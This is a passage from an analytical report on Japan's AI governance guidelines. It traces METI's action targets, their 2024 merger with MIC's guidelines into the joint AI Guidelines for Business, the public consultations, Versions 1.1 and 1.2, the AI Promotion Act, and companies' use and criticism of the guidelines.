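Sharing information (3-3) is especially important after delivery. New data may gradually diverge from the training data and make a system less accurate, so a developer has to explain to its customer why the system needs maintenance and what signs to look for. One company in the examples also explains to customers when they should not use its system, and asks them to sign a form confirming that they received the explanation.

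Target 3-4-1 is about who deals with uncertainty. One imaginary company planned to leave all the quality checks on its data to a developer, until it learned that only the owner can control the quality of data before handing it over. JEITA had the opposite worry: customers often choose the training data and decide how to use the system, and a small developer may have too little bargaining power to refuse responsibility for the consequences. It asked METI to call explicitly for a proper division of responsibility. METI replied that the practical examples already covered operators' responsibilities, but these are little help to a subcontractor because its customer may ignore them.

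The examples for incidents (3-4-2) include naming a responsible officer, setting up a contact point for outsiders and holding a rehearsal at least once a year.

### Records, evaluation and repetition

Targets 4-1 and 4-2 require records of the management system and of each AI system in operation. The hiring company would keep its gap analysis and log the shortlisting rates in every round. If another company built the system, that developer should support the monitoring. JEITA asked how much support developers had to give, and METI answered that they did not have to do the monitoring themselves or pay for it.

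One large company in the examples fears that staff at its contact point will miss the signs of a serious incident because they cannot follow the technical details, so it has them pass full details of enquiries to the AI specialists. At a small developer, by contrast, the experts know the projects so well that they may assume they have met the targets without checking.

Under target 4-3, the company considers publishing information about its AI governance. Listed companies can treat this disclosure as part of their reporting under the Corporate Governance Code. According to METI, European institutional investors had already begun to ask some companies about their AI governance.

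Target 5-1 requires a check by people independent of the management system. METI counts anyone not directly involved in designing or running the system as independent, so a colleague from the same department may qualify. One imaginary developer has no internal audit department and uses colleagues for the check, but finds they tend to be lenient with one another. It therefore has them report to an auditor who answers directly to the AI governance officer. The company considers this arrangement fully functional because the officer knows AI well. That seems optimistic, because the officer sees only what the lenient colleagues have written down.

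The company should also consider asking outsiders for their views (5-2). One developer declines because its customers use its AI only within their own businesses, so it sees no direct link to discrimination or consumer safety. A supplier of hiring systems could hardly give that reason, because its customers would also use the product internally, but on job applicants.

Finally, the company repeats its analysis of harms, social acceptance and proficiency (6-1). METI warns that repeating the analysis haphazardly leads to "governance fatigue". The company in the example reviews the situation regularly, even when nothing has gone wrong, and concentrates on major trends. METI lets the company decide how often to do this.

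### Evidence of use before 2024

Very little evidence shows how many companies used the METI Guidelines between 2021 and 2023, or whether the guidelines changed what those companies did. The expert group met five times between May 2021 and March 2022. One member wanted the government to keep collecting information on how companies used the guidelines and what problems they met, so that it could revise the guidelines. Panasonic, Mercari and Fujitsu described their own AI governance to the group, but Mizuho's minutes contain no figures on use of the guidelines.

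Fujitsu's case shows why such presentations are weak evidence. By March 2022 it had been trying out measures for more than three years, starting well before the METI Guidelines came out. It had also placed its AI ethics office directly under the president. Fujitsu did recommend the METI Guidelines to companies with fewer resources, and advised them to start with whatever they could manage.

One respondent to the consultation complained that audit firms were already selling assessments of AI proficiency based on guidelines still under consultation. This suggests some early commercial interest, though the respondent named no firms or clients. Deloitte AI Institute's *AIガバナンス サーベイ* (2023) mentioned the guidelines in its introduction as part of Japan's contribution to international discussion, but that isn't evidence that companies used them. MIC's *実態把握調査* (2024), a questionnaire on companies'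 awareness and use of AI guidelines, asked about the AI Guidelines for Business. It went out in October 2024 through three industry associations, with a target of about 50 responses.

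## How the two ministries merged their guidelines

By early 2023, a Japanese company that wanted official advice on AI had three guidelines to read: MIC's for developers, MIC's for users and METI's on internal governance. All three predated the spread of generative AI such as ChatGPT. On 26 May 2023, the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory panel led by Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, concluded in a tentative summary of AI issues that the government should consider revising its guidelines because of generative AI. The council also wanted to promote AI while setting "guardrails" against its risks, as Iino noted for METI. MIC and METI then set out to produce a single text that would be easier to follow, according to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024).

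Diplomacy was another reason. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and in May launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI and other advanced systems. By December the G7 had agreed on twelve principles for everyone involved with such systems and a code of conduct for the organisations that develop them. Japan had led the talks, so it could hardly leave the results out of its own guidance.

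### Drafting and consultation

The ministries formed a joint secretariat but kept separate expert bodies. MIC used the Conference, still under Osamu Sudo. METI set up a new Study Group on AI Guidelines for Business under Toshiya Watanabe, who had chaired its earlier expert group on AI. Boston Consulting Group ran the study group for METI and described the work in *令和5年度 デジタル取引環境整備事業* (2024). The study group's 18 members included the chief research officer of Preferred Networks and the heads of two consumer organisations. A working group of 11, most of them lawyers, dealt with the details. It included Hiroki Habuka, who had led METI's first report on agile governance and was by then at Kyoto University. METI's team met weekly with MIC to keep the two sides consistent.

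The public consultation ran from 20 January to 19 February 2024 and drew 3,947 comments, compared with 12 submissions on METI's guidelines in 2021. Individuals sent 3,506 of them, and 47 organisations sent the rest. Many respondents raised copyright and the use of illegal data to train AI. The two expert bodies discussed the results together on 14 March, and the ministries published Ver. 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April.

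Businesses mostly asked for softer wording and often got it. The table lists some of the main requests and the ministries' published replies.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Drop the statement that businesses have a duty to use AI to improve society (JEITA and others) | Softened: businesses should keep this aim in mind |
| Don't insist on formal documents (JDLA and others) | Added a note that any record will do if people can easily check it later |
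| Say how long companies should keep records (the Recording Industry Association of Japan) | Documents: "a certain period"; logs: the company decides, considering accident investigations and liability |
| Warn business users not to enter confidential information (JANE) | Added |
| Tell people about AI's drawbacks as well as its advantages (an individual) | Added |
| Define high-risk uses, such as decisions on jobs, credit and housing (BSA, a software industry group) | Noted for future updates |
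| Give examples of what counts as fair (the AI Governance Association) | Noted for future updates |
| Stop recommending external audits, because auditors have no agreed standards (Workday and others) | Noted for future updates |

The requests that the ministries only noted tended to be the difficult ones. The AI Governance Association warned that without examples, protecting fairness could become an empty formality. METI's expert group heard much the same argument in 2021, when a speaker suggested three levels of bias.

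One respondent complained that Japanese companies treat official guidelines as compulsory in practice, while foreign competitors feel no obligation to follow them. The ministries noted the comment, and in reply to several similar complaints they said that companies should act voluntarily, in light of the system's purpose and their own resources. This should reassure small firms, but it also makes it hard to tell when a company has done too little.

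### Three roles and ten principles

The joint guidelines cover all kinds of AI and divide businesses into three roles, which MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) defines as follows:

- an AI developer develops AI systems, or does research on AI;
- an AI provider builds AI into a product, service or business process and supplies it to others;
- an AI business user uses AI systems or services in its business.

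One company can have several roles. MIC's *(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business Appendix* (2024) gives the example of a corporate group that builds its own recruitment system. Its development division is the developer, its systems and personnel development divisions are the provider, and its recruitment departments are the business user. The applicants are "non-business users", whom the guidelines protect but do not address.

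The roles are closer to MIC's scheme than to METI's, since MIC had already distinguished developers, service providers and business users. This is probably the most useful change in the merger for a company that buys AI. Under METI's definitions, a bank that only read credit scores from an outside service had no action targets. As a business user under the merged guidelines, it should understand how accurate the scores are, watch for bias in the data it enters, have a person make a reasonable judgment about each applicant, and provide a contact for questions.

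The same ten principles apply to all three roles: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The list closely follows the seven Social Principles of 2019, but the ministries split "fairness, accountability and transparency" into three principles and added safety. Several of MIC's older principles now appear as details under these headings, such as user assistance under human-centric AI and the ability of systems to work together under innovation.

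Under the guidelines, companies should carry out the first seven principles themselves and work on the last three with the rest of society. Google and others objected that education and competition policy were mainly the government's job. The ministries kept the principles on these subjects, explaining that they only expected companies to cooperate.

### Where the older guidelines went

The ministries describe the main part as the "why" and "what" of AI governance and the appendix as the "how". The documents only partly support the idea that the main part is MIC's work and the appendix METI's.

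| Older text | Place in the joint guidelines |
|---|---|
| Social Principles | Basic philosophies and principles (Parts 2A and 2B) |
| MIC's two guidelines | Common principles (Part 2C) and the parts for each role (Parts 3 to 5), with explanations in Appendices 3 to 5 |
| METI Guidelines | Building AI governance (Part 2E), with action targets and examples in Appendix 2 |

METI's model also appears in the main part, where Part 2E presents the agile governance cycle and the role of management. METI's text was also one of the sources for the ten principles. A large part of the appendix explains the principles one by one, much as MIC's commentaries did. In the January 2024 draft, Appendix 2 took up 50 pages and Appendices 3 to 5 took up 77. The merger thus combined the commentary approach with the integration approach that METI's experts had preferred.

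The ministries kept the number and subject of action target 3-4-2, which covers preparing for incidents. They cited this target in 2024 when respondents asked for a contact point for people harmed by AI. They also kept METI's distinction between general targets and practical examples that a company may ignore.

Before the merger, target 3-1-3 asked data providers to describe the origin of their data. The joint guidelines exclude data providers, because the ministries thought it extremely difficult to apply guidance to sources that nobody controls, such as sensors or public websites. Whoever obtains the data for an AI system is now responsible for handling it properly, and should tell stakeholders how it was collected and labelled as far as this is reasonable. This makes sense for data gathered from the internet, but less sense when a company sells labelled data, because the seller knows far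 more about the data than its customers do.

Part 2D, which was new, brings in the Hiroshima principles. Under these principles, companies should, for example, look for weaknesses in advanced systems before and after release, report what the systems can and cannot do, and develop ways to identify AI-generated content where technically feasible. Developers of advanced systems should also follow the G7 code of conduct.

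A company that used the METI Guidelines can now work from Ver. 1.2 of the joint text:

1. Decide which of the three roles it has for each system.
2. Read Part 2E for the governance cycle and Appendix 2 for the action targets.
3. Read Part 2C for the ten principles, then Part 3 (developers), 4 (providers) or 5 (business users), with the appendix of the same number.
4. Add Part 2D if it works with advanced AI.
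5. Adapt the checklist and worksheet in Appendix 7, which are available only in Japanese.

The fictional hiring company from the METI example has all three roles because it built its screening system for its own use. As a developer, it should check that its training data are representative. As a provider, it should regularly test the system's output for bias, and as a business user, it should watch for bias in what its recruiters enter.

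### Versions 1.1 and 1.2

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document". In 2024 JEITA and others asked for a schedule of updates, but the ministries did not set one. METI official Shiho Nagano said in July 2025 that updates came about once or twice a year, with no fixed frequency. Ver. 1.01 followed Ver. 1.0 on 22 November 2024, and Ver. 1.1 followed on 28 March 2025, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）概要* (2025) shows that Ver. 1.1 had the same overall structure as the original.

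Ver. 1.2, of 31 March 2026, made larger additions, which the ministries had set out in a presentation earlier that month. They defined AI agents as systems that sense their environment and act autonomously to achieve particular goals. They also added "physical AI", which acts on the physical world through machinery such as robots. The ministries advised providers to give agents only the permissions they need and to build in points where a person decides. They advised business users to check regularly what the agents have done. They also warned that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are a plausible explanation, not a description of how it reached the decision. A company that logs such explanations for an audit may therefore learn little about what went wrong.

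Other changes settled questions about roles. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) and supplies the resulting system is both a developer and a provider. A company that uses a code-generating AI to write a system and supplies that system to others is both a business user and a provider.

The ministries also reclassified discriminatory output as an ethical and legal risk instead of a technical one, because technical properties alone are not enough to judge whether an output is discriminatory. They partly answered BSA's 2024 request by referring readers to the European Union's list of high-risk uses. The list is only a reference, so it creates no extra obligations in Japan.

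The two ministries still have separate expert bodies. According to the secretariat of MIC's groups, in the year to March 2026 MIC's AI governance study group did most of its work on the update and the Conference approved the important decisions, while METI's study group met separately. Ver. 1.2 was still the latest version in August 2026.

### The AI Promotion Act

Meanwhile, Japan had passed its first general law on AI. The government consulted on an interim report in the winter of 2024–25 and received 4,557 comments. The Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-related Technology (AI Promotion Act) followed on 4 June 2025 and came fully into force on 1 September. One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) explained in a newsletter that the Act contains no penalties and that only one of its 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies. This is Article 7, under which businesses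 should try to actively use AI and must cooperate with government measures.

Article 13 is the basis for a government guideline on the proper development and use of AI. The government held two one-week consultations on it. The first, on an outline, drew 352 comments, including calls for penalties and for compulsory labels on AI-generated content, according to the Cabinet Office's summary. The second, on the full draft, drew 377. The Cabinet Office reported that some respondents again wanted compulsory labelling, while others wanted to leave matters to business because tracing the owner of every piece of training data would be expensive. The government's AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the guideline on 19 December 2025, eight days after the second consultation closed, which left little time for major changes.

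The new guideline did not replace the joint AI Guidelines for Business. It addresses a wider audience, including the general public and public bodies, while the joint guidelines give companies more detailed advice. MIC and METI added a reference to the Act in the introduction of Ver. 1.2. One Asia Lawyers describes the result as two layers, a basic law with almost no obligations for companies and soft law that fills in the practical details. The voluntary approach therefore continues, now supported by a statute. This may change, because the government promised in its second AI plan, of July 2026, to keep reviewing the whole system, including the Act.

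Companies also have more soft law to keep track of. In January 2026 JANE commented on a separate draft code on generative AI and intellectual property, which would have companies "comply or explain". JANE asked which article of the Act the code was based on and what would count as an adequate explanation. It also asked that companies be allowed to use existing corporate reports instead of writing new ones.

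### Use and criticism since 2024

Most of the evidence of use comes from companies' own accounts, which the ministries print in the appendix to encourage others. Some of these accounts concern the older METI Guidelines. NEC rated its maturity on a five-level scale for each of the 21 action targets and used the results to plan improvements. Panasonic based the first version of its internal ethics checklist on the METI Guidelines, and Toshiba consulted them when setting up its AI governance. Although these companies did use the guidelines, the ministries chose them partly for that reason. For Ver. 1.2, the ministries updated five accounts and added IBM and Amazon Web Services. Accounts from companies this large are of limited help to small firms.

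The joint text has also been a basis for more specialised guidance. In January 2024, while the joint text was still a draft, the Japan Digital Health Alliance published a guide to generative AI for healthcare businesses. The alliance relied on the joint guidelines for general matters and added a checklist and more concrete advice on handling health data and explaining services to users.

The guidelines' length is a problem for newcomers. The draft appendix ran to more than 140 pages before the checklist and the case studies. One individual proposed deleting all of Appendix 2, arguing that company law and the Corporate Governance Code already covered the subject, but the ministries kept it. Members of their expert bodies later warned that the growing volume could burden local governments and small businesses. METI responded with a draft handbook for beginners, and MIC with a chatbot that helps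 readers find the relevant passages. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) thought that Ver. 1.2 and these tools made the guidelines easier to use in practice. The tools may well help, but the guidelines are no longer the simple guide the ministries set out to write, since readers need a handbook and a chatbot to use them.

In its February 2024 submission, JANE pointed out that the non-binding text also contained matters that existing law already required. It reserved its final opinion until it knew more about future legislation and certification. Mitsubishi Electric asked why obeying the law was not itself one of the principles. The ministries answered that every business must obey the law anyway, so that duty ranks above the ten principles. That is logical, but a reader still has to work out which sentences describe legal duties and which are advice.

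JANE, JEITA and Keidanren also asked what companies would gain by following the guidelines. A respondent had asked METI the same question in 2021, warning that nobody might refer to the guidelines if there was nothing to gain. METI had replied that managing risks was important for getting the greatest benefit from AI. In 2024 the ministries only noted the question.

The law firm Resonate argued that companies' own checks for bias were not enough and suggested that they report their findings publicly so that outsiders could verify them. The ministries referred the firm to a passage that asks providers to monitor their systems for bias, the kind of self-checking Resonate considered inadequate. Stricter rules for the riskiest uses might meet less resistance than the ministries' caution implies. Ogawa (2024), who interviewed businesses and surveyed the public for a University of Tokyo working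 paper, found that both groups widely accepted regulating AI more strictly where the risks are greater.
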